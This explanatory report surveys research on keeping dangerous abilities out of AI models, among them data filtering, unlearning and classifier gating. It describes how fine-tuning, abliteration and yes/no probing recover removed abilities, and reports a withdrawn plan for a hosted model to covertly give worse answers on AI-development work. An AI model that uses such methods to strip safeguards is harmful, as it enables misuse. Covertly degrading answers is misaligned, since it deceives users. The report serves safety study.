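Evo 2 alone can't show how much ability an exclusion removes, because nobody has trained an otherwise identical model that includes the missing viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with smaller models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained new versions of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

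They also varied how much they removed. The widest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8 per cent of the entries in the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11 per cent.

The researchers then tested the models on filling in hidden amino acids, ranking mutations by their effect, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins, and the loss grew with model size. On the mutation task, the loss was statistically significant only in the two largest models.

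Larger filtered models performed better on viruses than smaller ones, but unfiltered models improved much faster with size. The table shows this for the mutation test, which compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The filtered models in this comparison were trained without any viral proteins.

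| Proteins tested | Gain from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, unfiltered | Same gain, filtered | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

The non-viral row shows that the models lost almost nothing outside the withheld subject, which is good for developers. On the folding test, the largest filtered model even gained 0.6 percentage points on non-viral proteins.

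The effect of filtering varied a lot between viruses, which the averages don't show. More than three-quarters of the largest model's loss in performance at filling in amino acids came from a single family, the one the unfiltered model performed best on. That family was also the only one for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had any effect on the mutation test. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter protects equally well against every virus it covers.

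Wider filters worked better, but not in proportion to the data they removed. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing about 42 times as many entries made the loss only 1.6 times as large.

### What recovery cost

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. They counted an ability as recovered once the model scored as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. On average, models of every size recovered the ability to fill in amino acids and to rank mutations, though scores on a few individual mutation tests still fell short.

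The most expensive recovery was for amino acids in the largest model. It cost between 47 and 79 dollars, assuming that a specialised chip rents for 4 dollars an hour. The study gives the smaller models' costs as amounts of computation, which convert to dollars at the same rate as follows:

| Parameters | Approximate cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
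| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Larger models need more computation to regain the lost ability, partly because each training step takes more and partly because they have lost more. Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The experiment can't show whether the trend continues from three billion parameters to Evo 2's 40 billion.

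By a standard rule of thumb, recovery took less than 0.5% of the computation originally used to train the largest model. A change this small could easily fall below a legal threshold based on computation, such as the European Union's for modified models.

Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. In the 650-million-parameter model, this loss was at least ten times smaller than the gap on viral proteins that fine-tuning had closed, so it would hardly discourage anyone from fine-tuning.

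Training without any viral data also restored some of the ability. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose more than halfway to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so it stayed ahead. A biotechnology company that trains a filtered model on its own harmless measurements could therefore undo part of the filtering without meaning to.

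The 80-dollar figure covers only the computing for one successful run, not wages, failed attempts or the work of finding and preparing data, although most of the relevant protein data is public. The researchers trained each model only once and studied only one family of models, which is relatively weak on viruses even without filtering. They trained for less time than ESM-2's original developers did, and the loss from filtering was still growing when they stopped. A fully trained model might have lost more and cost more to restore.

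### Slower and partial recovery in Evo 2

Earlier experiments on Evo 2 found less complete recovery. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) created a set of tests called BioRiskEval and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses. The model quickly learned to predict the DNA of close relatives of those viruses. For more distant relatives, it improved slowly in one case and not significantly in another, even after much more training. Its score for ranking mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, which is close to an unfiltered model's score but still indicates a weak match with laboratory results.

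Black and colleagues reached a similar result with a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each letter that actually came next. A model that guesses at random among the four letters of DNA scores 4, and a perfect one scores 1. On viruses held back from the fine-tuning, Evo 2's median score improved from 3.83 to 3.55, so it remained much closer to guessing than to knowing. The improvement was not significantly larger than that of a version fine-tuned on bacteriophages. On a separate test of predicting a viral trait, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, while an existing specialist tool scored 0.8.

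Black and colleagues had limited computing power and had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once, so they may have underestimated what fine-tuning can do. Still, someone who wanted these abilities for a harmful purpose would have had little reason to start with Evo 2.

### Deep Ignorance and the price of 10,000 steps

The best evidence that the effects of filtering last comes from a language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. Software searched each document for suspicious terms. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, more than 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless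 ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training.

The filtered models did badly on questions about the withheld subject and about as well as an unfiltered model on everything else. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the withheld subject, where a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not weaken the effect of filtering at all, but it quickly undid a leading safeguard added after training.

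Filtering training data holds up to more fine-tuning than refusal training does, because fine-tuning has to teach the model the missing facts and how they fit together. This takes many more examples than teaching it to stop refusing.

Each step of fine-tuning costs very little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50 today, or half a cent per step. At that rate, removing a safeguard that fails after 100 steps would cost 50 cents, and removing one that lasts 10,000 steps would cost $50. The second safeguard is a hundred times as durable, but a fraud gang or a drug company could easily afford to remove either. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who can run 100 steps already has the chips, code and skill to run thousands.

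They expect good data to be the larger expense. The research dataset they used in their attacks, together with related datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create, and that material was fairly harmless. A deployer restoring a language model's knowledge might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and expert help. For the protein models, that expense was close to zero because the sequences were already public. The skill needed is also falling. Righetti and colleagues found that a coding agent let someone with no background in biology partly restore Evo 2's withheld ability.

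O'Brien and colleagues also confirmed that a user can get around filtering by supplying the missing information. When they gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. They suggest that a developer of a hosted model could take advantage of this by filtering the model for everyone and connecting a database of sensitive knowledge only for approved users, such as a vaccine laboratory.

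### From a better score to a working virus

None of these experiments shows that a restored model would help anyone make a dangerous virus. Filling in hidden amino acids more accurately is an improvement in prediction, and Maiwald and colleagues say no existing benchmark links such an improvement to biological risk for this kind of model. They did not try to estimate the link themselves.

The bacteriophage project gives some idea of how hard it is to turn a genome design into a working organism. McCarty points out in *AI-Designed Phages* that Evo 2's first genome designs existed only on a computer. To find out whether the later designs worked, scientists had to build the DNA and test it in living bacteria. About 94 per cent failed, even though the developers wanted the model to be good at this task, had trained it on closely related examples, and had chosen a very small genome of 11 genes.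 Someone with a restored model but no laboratory would have only untested sequences.

Low scores offer limited reassurance because, as Black and colleagues note, failure matters far less in misuse than in medicine. A company can't sell a vaccine that usually doesn't work, but a model that produces mostly useless designs could still be dangerous if one of them worked. They therefore want tests that can rule out harm with reasonable confidence, which an average score can't do.

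Righetti and colleagues think a restored Evo 2 poses a low risk, mainly because other public models already outperform it. They worry more about future models protected the same way. Their recommendations include mandatory screening by companies that make DNA to order, since a customer who has removed a model's limits still needs someone to make the physical DNA.

### Controlling the data instead of the model

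If restoring a withheld ability requires the withheld data, governments could restrict access to that data. Producing the data can cost far more than training the model. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of the protein model, cost around $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public collection of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion.

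*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of the data and would stay unrestricted. As the levels rise, the data holder would log each use, then also check users' identities, and for the top two levels also approve the work. The highest level covers data that could teach a model how to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous.

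Researchers would work with the most sensitive data inside a secure computer system. They would send their code to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. England's OpenSAFELY system already lets researchers study health records this way. Training a large model there would take far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to pay for a shared system so that small laboratories aren't shut out.

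Restricting access to data could seriously hinder legitimate research. Scientists who apply for human genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health sometimes wait months, and refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues would guarantee decisions by a deadline and allow appeals to an independent body. They would also lift the restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing does the most good.

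The case for Bloomfield and colleagues' plan depends on models being unable to infer what was left out of their training data, and the experiments mostly support this. In the ESM-2 study, removing some viral families from training had little effect on the models' performance on others, so a model seems to need data on a family to perform well on it. Evo 2's slow recovery across wider evolutionary gaps fits that pattern, but the partial recovery from non-viral measurements does not. The group accepts that it would have to revise the levels if future models generalise well from unrestricted data.

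A larger weakness is that the proposal covers only newly created data. Maiwald and colleagues restored their models with proteins from public databases, and no new rule can recall the copies that laboratories around the world already hold. The controls could still make future measurements harder to get than bare sequences, and those measurements may be more useful for harm. The controls would do less against an organisation that produces its own data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on how to govern such models, points out that outsiders can't easily judge what a model could do with data that a company or government keeps private.

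## Removing an ability after training: Reflection's experiments

Withholding data works only if the developer decides what to leave out before training. Often an unwanted ability is found only in the finished model, for instance when testers discover that it can plan a break-in to a company's network. Retraining without the relevant data could cost as much as the original training, so the developer would rather delete just that ability, which researchers call unlearning, and release the model with its other abilities intact.

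Reflection, an American company, has a practical interest in the problem. In October 2026 it released the weights of its first open model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, according to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. A month later two of its researchers, Drew Proud and Nick Fram, published *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They tried existing unlearning methods on much smaller public models, and none did what a developer would need.

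### The goal

If a developer has deleted an ability instead of suppressing it, stripping the model's refusals should recover very little. Proud and Fram write this goal as two conditions:

damage(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε

max over a and f of score_f(round(a(θ))) ≤ τ

Here θ₀ is the original parameters and θ the edited ones. The first condition keeps the damage to all the other abilities below a bound, ε. In the second, a is any modification within an attacker's fixed budget, f is any way of asking the question, and "round" converts the parameters to the less precise numbers people usually use to run a model. The score on the unwanted ability must stay below τ for every combination, so the edit fails if even one question format or modification brings the ability back.

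The attacker's computation is capped because an attacker with unlimited computation could train a new model from scratch. The developer's practical aim is therefore to increase the computation needed to recover the removed ability, without damaging related useful skills.

Proud and Fram didn't want to train models on hazardous material, so they used harmless stand-ins: geography facts, invented facts about film directors, and the ability to write Perl code. Perl was a suitable stand-in because it resembles Python and Bash, which the model had to retain, much as dangerous biology resembles medicine. For each of those two languages, any drop in the share of problems the model solved had to be less than 10 percentage points.

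### Facts that a model won't state but still recognises

In the geography test, the researchers trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse the target questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if somebody removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as one about the capital of Canada. A much smaller model then proposed candidate answers (Toronto, Vancouver, Ottawa), and the researchers asked both copies to say yes or no to each one. They chose the candidate for which "yes" was most probable relative to "no". When the right answer was among the candidates, this method found it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the original model.

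This was useless as an attack, because over all 159 questions it was right 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 85.2 per cent for the small model's own majority answer. But it shows that most of the knowledge had survived.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) goes further than refusal training because it disrupts the model's internal activity on the target subject. After the deepest RMU edits, the models ranked the right completion of a sentence first only 47 to 60 per cent of the time, but the yes-or-no method still picked the right answer for every fact. All 24 versions of the edit also damaged other abilities more than the researchers allowed, so RMU failed both conditions.

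To answer a direct question, a model must retrieve a stored fact and put it into words. An edit can make a refusal or a wrong name more likely while leaving the association between Canada and Ottawa intact. A yes-or-no question can still reveal that association because the model doesn't have to produce the name itself. Similarly, people can fail to recall an actor's name but recognise it as soon as somebody says it.

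Earlier work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, which Proud and Fram cite, gives another reason to doubt that such a model has forgotten. Training an RMU-edited model on unrelated text restored its accuracy. The text presumably didn't contain the missing facts, so the model must still have had them.

The film-director test is harder to interpret. After the researchers removed the refusals from five defended models, the models named the right director at most 46 per cent of the time but ranked the right one first among four candidates at least 94 per cent of the time. The two figures come from different sets of questions, and the researchers had tuned the attack to remove refusals rather than to recover facts. The poor recall could come from the defence or from damage done by the attack.

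The researchers also tried to make the refusals harder to remove. Training against abliteration, a direct edit that removes refusals, preserved at least 89 per cent of them under that attack. But even the smallest amount of further training the researchers measured broke the refusals in all the toughened models.

### Perl: too much damage or too little removal

A skill such as programming involves many parts of a model, and Proud and Fram first edited all 36 of Qwen3-8B's layers at once. The model initially solved 93.9 per cent of the Perl problems. Its score declined slowly over hundreds of training steps, then fell from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent within six steps. A developer trying to stop at a particular level would have had almost no warning of the drop.

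Tracking the probability a model assigns to correct Perl code takes less work than running test programs at every step, but it didn't help. The researchers applied the same threshold on this probability to two removal methods. When the models crossed it, those edited with one method had lost 76 to 93 per cent of their working Perl, while those edited with the other had lost only 8 to 15 per cent.

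Removing Perl also damaged related skills. In three of five attempts to stop an all-layer edit at the right moment, the model lost too much of its Bash before it had lost enough Perl. The researchers then added Bash to the examples of what the model should keep, but the same thing happened in all five new attempts. Adding Bash clearly didn't solve the problem, but the researchers had also changed other details between the two sets of attempts, so the results don't show that it made the problem worse.

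Editing a single layer worked much better at first. The model's Perl ability declined smoothly, and in all five runs the researchers found a point at which it had lost about half of that ability without exceeding any limit on damage. They then trained each model on eight examples, and every one regained at least half of what it had lost. For example, a model that had dropped from solving 94 per cent of the problems to 41 per cent would recover to about 68 per cent or higher. Eight examples are too few to teach a programming language, so most of the skill must have still been in the model.

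A separate experiment, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), found the same weakness when the target was deceptive behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples restored the behaviour in open-weight models after it had been removed.

### Rounding errors and attempts to locate knowledge

Gentle edits can also be lost when the developer saves the model. Developers usually train a model with 32 bits per parameter and release it with 16. Near 0.0123, the values in the common 16-bit format are about 0.00006 apart, so changes smaller than about 0.00003 disappear in the saved file. In some early Perl runs, the effect of the removal looked 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than it had during training.

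Rounding can also weaken an attack, and it erased about 82 per cent of the gain from the gentlest attempt to retrain the model in Perl. Stronger training kept nearly all of its gain, so rounding is not a defence. However, a developer who tests anything other than the exact file it will release may conclude that the removal works better or worse than it does.

A developer who could find the parameters that hold the unwanted knowledge might be able to remove enough of it without doing too much damage. Proud and Fram tried four ways of finding them, and none clearly beat an untargeted edit. Edits using one method cut accuracy on film facts from 90 per cent to between 66 and 70 before they began to damage neighbouring facts. Edits using another seemed to resist retraining better than RMU did, but so did several edits to randomly chosen parts of the model. They suspect that pre-training scatters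 related concepts across shared parameters, in which case there would be no separate set of parameters to remove.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Researchers have been trying to make removal last for several years. An influential early attempt was TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented as the first safeguard to withstand a wide range of such attacks. The developer first removes the ability by some ordinary method. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker's further training and adjusts the original parameters so that the simulated attack achieves less. In simplified form, training minimises

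λ₁ × (attacker's success after the simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss of other abilities),

where the two λs set how much the developer cares about each.

The standard test in this field is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Guessing scores 25 per cent. An unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.5 per cent on the biosecurity questions. RMU reduced this to 31.2, but the average rose back to 64.9 after 26 simulated attackers trained the model further. With TAR, the average after the attacks was 35.2.

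That protection lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average, a loss few deployers would accept if they had a choice of models. TAR was also less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in its training. More generally, Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers have found that the best methods hold for only several hundred steps.

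### Blocking future learning

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning a chosen subject at all. During training, gradients determine how far and in which direction each example moves each parameter. Older methods change a model's answers but can leave these gradients large, so training on new examples quickly undoes the edit.

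The researchers concentrate on gates, small units inside the network that let a signal through or hold it back. For one gate, the gradient is

c × φ′(u) × h,

where h is what enters the gate's layer, u is the gate's own combined input, φ′(u) is how steeply the gate responds at that point, and c is the signal from the rest of the network. When u is very negative the gate is almost completely shut and its response is nearly flat. The gradient is then close to zero, and training barely changes the gate's parameters. The developer trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to see which gates open, then goes back to the original and pushes those gates towards the flat region.

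With this defence, a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr scored 34.1 per cent on the biosecurity questions after further training, compared with 65.4 per cent for the undefended version. However, plain RMU did almost as well. A November proposal, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), also used Zephyr and added a defence to NPO, another older method.

| Test | Defence | Biosecurity score after further training |
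|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues (Llama) | None | 70.5% |
| | RMU | 64.9% |
| | TAR | 35.2% |
| Li and colleagues (Zephyr) | None | 65.4% |
| | RMU | 34.8% |
| | Gradient sealing | 34.1% |
| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Zephyr) | NPO | 63% |
| | NPO with added defence | 36% |

RMU failed in the 2024 test but withstood the attack in the 2026 one. The models differ, but the more likely explanation is that Li and colleagues used a much milder attack. If so, their figure of 34.1 per cent is weak evidence of how RMU would fare against a determined attacker. The November result is also tentative, because it comes from retraining on only 60 examples.

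Li and colleagues also ran a harder test of whether the defence could stop models from learning facts they had never seen about invented authors. The score measures how much of each answer a model can reproduce. Gradient sealing helped some small models, but on the largest Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, the score partway through the attack was 92.9 with the defence and 90.9 without it. When the developer had trained the defence on exactly the data the attacker later used, the score fell to 45.1, but a real developer can't count on knowing that data. The seal was also only partial, making the selected gates' response about 24 per cent flatter on the forbidden subject in a smaller model.

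Three smaller models treated with the method could still learn economics about as well as undefended ones. This matters because legitimate deployers would avoid a model that resisted all fine-tuning.

### Why deleting the information isn't enough

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that removing every trace of the information from a model does not guarantee that it will recover slowly, so incomplete deletion may not fully explain these failures.

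Their simplest example is a model with one parameter, a. The input x is either +1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs a × x. The developer removes the ability by setting a to 0. The model now outputs 0 every time, so its output reveals nothing about the right answer. But the error on each example is

½(a − 1)²,

which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is right every time. The developer deleted everything the model had learned, but learning it again was trivially easy.

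Now suppose the output is a × b × x. With a = 0 and b = 1, one step again restores the ability. With both at 0, ordinary training never restores it, because the slope is zero in both directions. The two models give identical outputs, so no set of questions could tell a developer which one it had. (An attacker could rescue the second by changing b by hand.)

The effect also appears in real networks. Rosati and colleagues removed an ability from a small language model, then rewrote its parameters without changing any of its outputs. Retraining took 25 steps instead of 280, in a single comparison. They made a similar change to the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data. The filtered model then learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered one, but it still scored 54 per cent on new questions, against 60 for the unfiltered model. That gap is uncertain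 because there were only three runs of each, and the apparent durability of filtering may depend more on the form of the parameters than it seemed to.

Rosati and colleagues say that unlearning and filtering can still slow an attacker down, but they object to treating deletion as a guarantee. A developer who wants to promise that attackers will be slow to recover a removed ability has to give evidence about how the model learns, as well as what knowledge it contains.

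### How much Reflection's results settle

Proud and Fram conclude that "post-hoc unlearning cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today." The evidence supports this conclusion. The negative result is more credible because it comes from a company that would benefit from a working method, and the other experiments also support it.

Reflection's experiments don't show that removal is impossible. The largest model edited has 8 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Beam, and nobody knows whether larger models keep their abilities more separate or more entangled. Many of the methods came from work on privacy, where the aim is to make a model forget a person or a book and nobody is trying to restore the information. Several experiments used only one or a few runs.

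The stand-ins may also be misleading about how hard dangerous abilities are to remove. The capital of Canada appears in very many documents, so it's probably harder to erase than an obscure laboratory technique. But a dangerous ability in biology combines many facts and skills that medical researchers need, so it could be harder to remove cleanly than Perl.

Reflection plans to try different methods. One would disrupt the links between the steps of a dangerous task but leave the individual facts alone, since many of them have harmless uses. Another would steer everything the model learns about a subject into a separate set of parameters during training, so that the developer can remove them afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues had already worked on localising knowledge in this way in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). The developer would have to choose the subjects before training, which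 gives up much of the appeal of removing abilities afterwards.

Proud and Fram believe there is time for this because open-weight models haven't yet reached the level at which removal becomes critical. That view suits Reflection, which has just released a large open-weight model. In cybersecurity, there may be little time left if open-weight models are only four to seven months behind hosted ones.

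### What a higher recovery cost would be worth

Even an imperfect removal would deter some deployers. Suppose, with invented figures, that it raised the cost of restoring an ability from $100 to $20,000. A petty fraudster who expected to make $5,000 would give up, but an investment fund that expected to make $2 million would still pay to restore the ability.

The cost of restoring an ability may matter less than the skill and data required. A general tool such as Heretic couldn't do it automatically if it took a good collection of specialist data. A programmer could write eight Perl examples in an afternoon, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining data on a hazardous subject would slow attackers much.

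Durable removal would also stop deployers from weakening a limit by accident. If only deliberate training on the forbidden subject could restore the ability, most deployers would never restore it, and an investigator would have better evidence that anyone who did had intended to.

Making a removed ability harder to restore protects a model only until somebody restores it and publishes the result, but the delay could still give other defences, such as DNA screening, time to improve. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, recommends combining limits on training data, changes to the model's parameters and filters around the model, because they fail in different ways. The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on the data limits and parameter changes.

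## Claude Fable 5: a hosted model with restricted subjects

Anthropic keeps the parameters of its Claude models private, so it can put filters around a model and change those filters after release. In June 2026 it used such filters to sell one model as Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations and as Claude Fable 5 to everyone else. When a request to Fable 5 touches certain subjects, a weaker model takes over.

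### One model in two forms

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. The restricted abilities are therefore gated, meaning that Fable 5 still has them but ordinary customers can't use them.

Anthropic had considered models this capable too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April it gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected security teams and companies that maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it put Fable 5 on general sale and let the same partners upgrade to Mythos 5, which has no cybersecurity limits. Both models cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written.

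Biology was the other main worry. In one test, models of this class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Gene therapy designers need this skill, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic also ran an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an AI expert and Mythos 5, planned how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three general biologists produced better plans than all three plant disease specialists. Six plans are too few to prove much, but the result suggests the model can make up for missing expertise. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

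### From request to fallback

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort requests and outputs into allowed and blocked. They look for four things: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building leading AI models. A request goes through these steps:

1. The customer sends a request to Fable 5, and the classifiers check it.
2. If no classifier responds, Fable 5 answers with its full ability. The classifiers also check what it writes.
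3. If a classifier responds in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user which model it used.
4. If the request came from a deployer's own software, Anthropic by default blocks it and returns the reason. The deployer can have its software try another model, or switch on automatic fallback to Opus.

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback. In cybersecurity, where the classifiers catch most requests, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

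A customer can't remove these limits with fine-tuning or a program such as Heretic, because the classifiers run outside the model on computers the customer doesn't control. The customer can still try to word requests so that the classifiers miss them. Outside testers working for rewards found no general way to do this in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

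### The cost of false alarms

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin was much larger than for any earlier model. With a larger margin, a request that gets past a classifier is more likely to be one that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution.

A wide margin is expensive because harmful requests are rare. If a share h of requests is harmful, and the classifier flags a share s of harmful requests and a share f of harmless ones, then

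share of flagged requests that are harmful = hs / (hs + (1 − h)f).

Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the classifier flags 99 per cent of harmful requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones. Only about one flagged request in 200 is then harmful. Now suppose Anthropic widens the margin to catch 99.9 per cent of harmful requests, which raises the share of harmless requests flagged to 5 per cent. Out of a million requests, the classifier stops about one more harmful request and flags about 30,000 more harmless ones. That could be worth it if the one harmful request would have helped someone make a weapon, but the customers who sent the 30,000 harmless ones would get worse answers.

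Some of the false alarms were absurd. The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that other false alarms stopped some users' sessions partway through a task.

A false alarm that sends a user to Opus 4.8 is less disruptive than one that ends in a refusal, since Opus was Anthropic's best generally available model until that week. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies to critics that the alternative to using Opus in 5 per cent of sessions was using it in all of them, because Anthropic was never going to offer the public Mythos 5. This is a good defence of the limits for most customers, but hardly for a biologist, who at launch paid for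 Fable 5 and got Opus for nearly everything.

### The hidden limit on AI development

Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but a written ban does little to stop people willing to break it, so Anthropic decided to enforce the ban through the model. It said it was concerned that Claude would speed up work on powerful AI by other developers who lacked "commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The limit targets work on pre-training software, the systems that spread training across many chips, and the design of those chips.

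At first, Anthropic planned to hide from users when this limit applied. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but less well. Willison (2026) quoted the original wording, which lists three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, applying "steering vectors" (adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

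That estimate is an average over all customers, and the limit could have affected a noticeable part of the work of an organisation that trains models. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and these each sent an average number of requests, the limit would have applied to 30 per cent of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer.

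The plan appeared in one section of a 319-page document, and AI researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected their objections:

- Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for research in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the plan "secret sabotage". Ball said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
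- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power.
- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limit would hinder people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model and considered the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology consistent, but objected to the model becoming less intelligent without notice to the user. Lambert asked why Anthropic could not use a visible classifier for AI research if it could use one for biological weapons. According to Understanding AI, other critics pointed out that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model.

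Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as those on the other subjects already did. On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card to match, and the section on these limits no longer contains the 0.03 per cent estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, published on 27 November, relies on the withdrawn June wording and describes the hidden limit as if it were still in force.

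### Why a developer might hide a limit

In its apology, Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version. Mowshowitz explains that if users are notified when a classifier responds, a determined user can learn which requests are blocked and keep trying until one gets through. To compensate, the developer has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. If the limit is hidden, users don't get this feedback, and the developer can keep the limit narrow.

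A hidden limit makes people doubt answers it didn't affect. Any engineer whose code fails may wonder whether Fable 5 made it worse on purpose. Mowshowitz argues that openly downgrading 0.3 per cent of requests would do less damage than secretly downgrading 0.03 per cent, if the secrecy made people worry about 3 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument seems right. A deployer who knows that Fable 5 has handed over to Opus can check the answer or use another company's model, whereas one who doesn't know might build a product on the weaker answer.

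Mowshowitz also defends part of Anthropic's position. All AI companies train their models to avoid certain outputs, often in ways users can't see, and Anthropic has a legitimate interest in not helping its rivals. But a model that deliberately gives a particular customer worse answers is different from one with a fixed weakness. Independent testers have a reasonable chance of finding a fixed weakness, but they may never see the worse answers if only a few organisations receive them.

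The reversal addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, because Anthropic still uses the unrestricted model for its own AI research. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not doubled the pace of its AI progress. If the model speeds up AI research only modestly, restricting it protects the world less, and the commercial motive looks larger by comparison. But a modest gain for a careless developer could still matter, and Anthropic can't easily tell which of its customers are careless.

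### The export controls of June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was already in court with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude.

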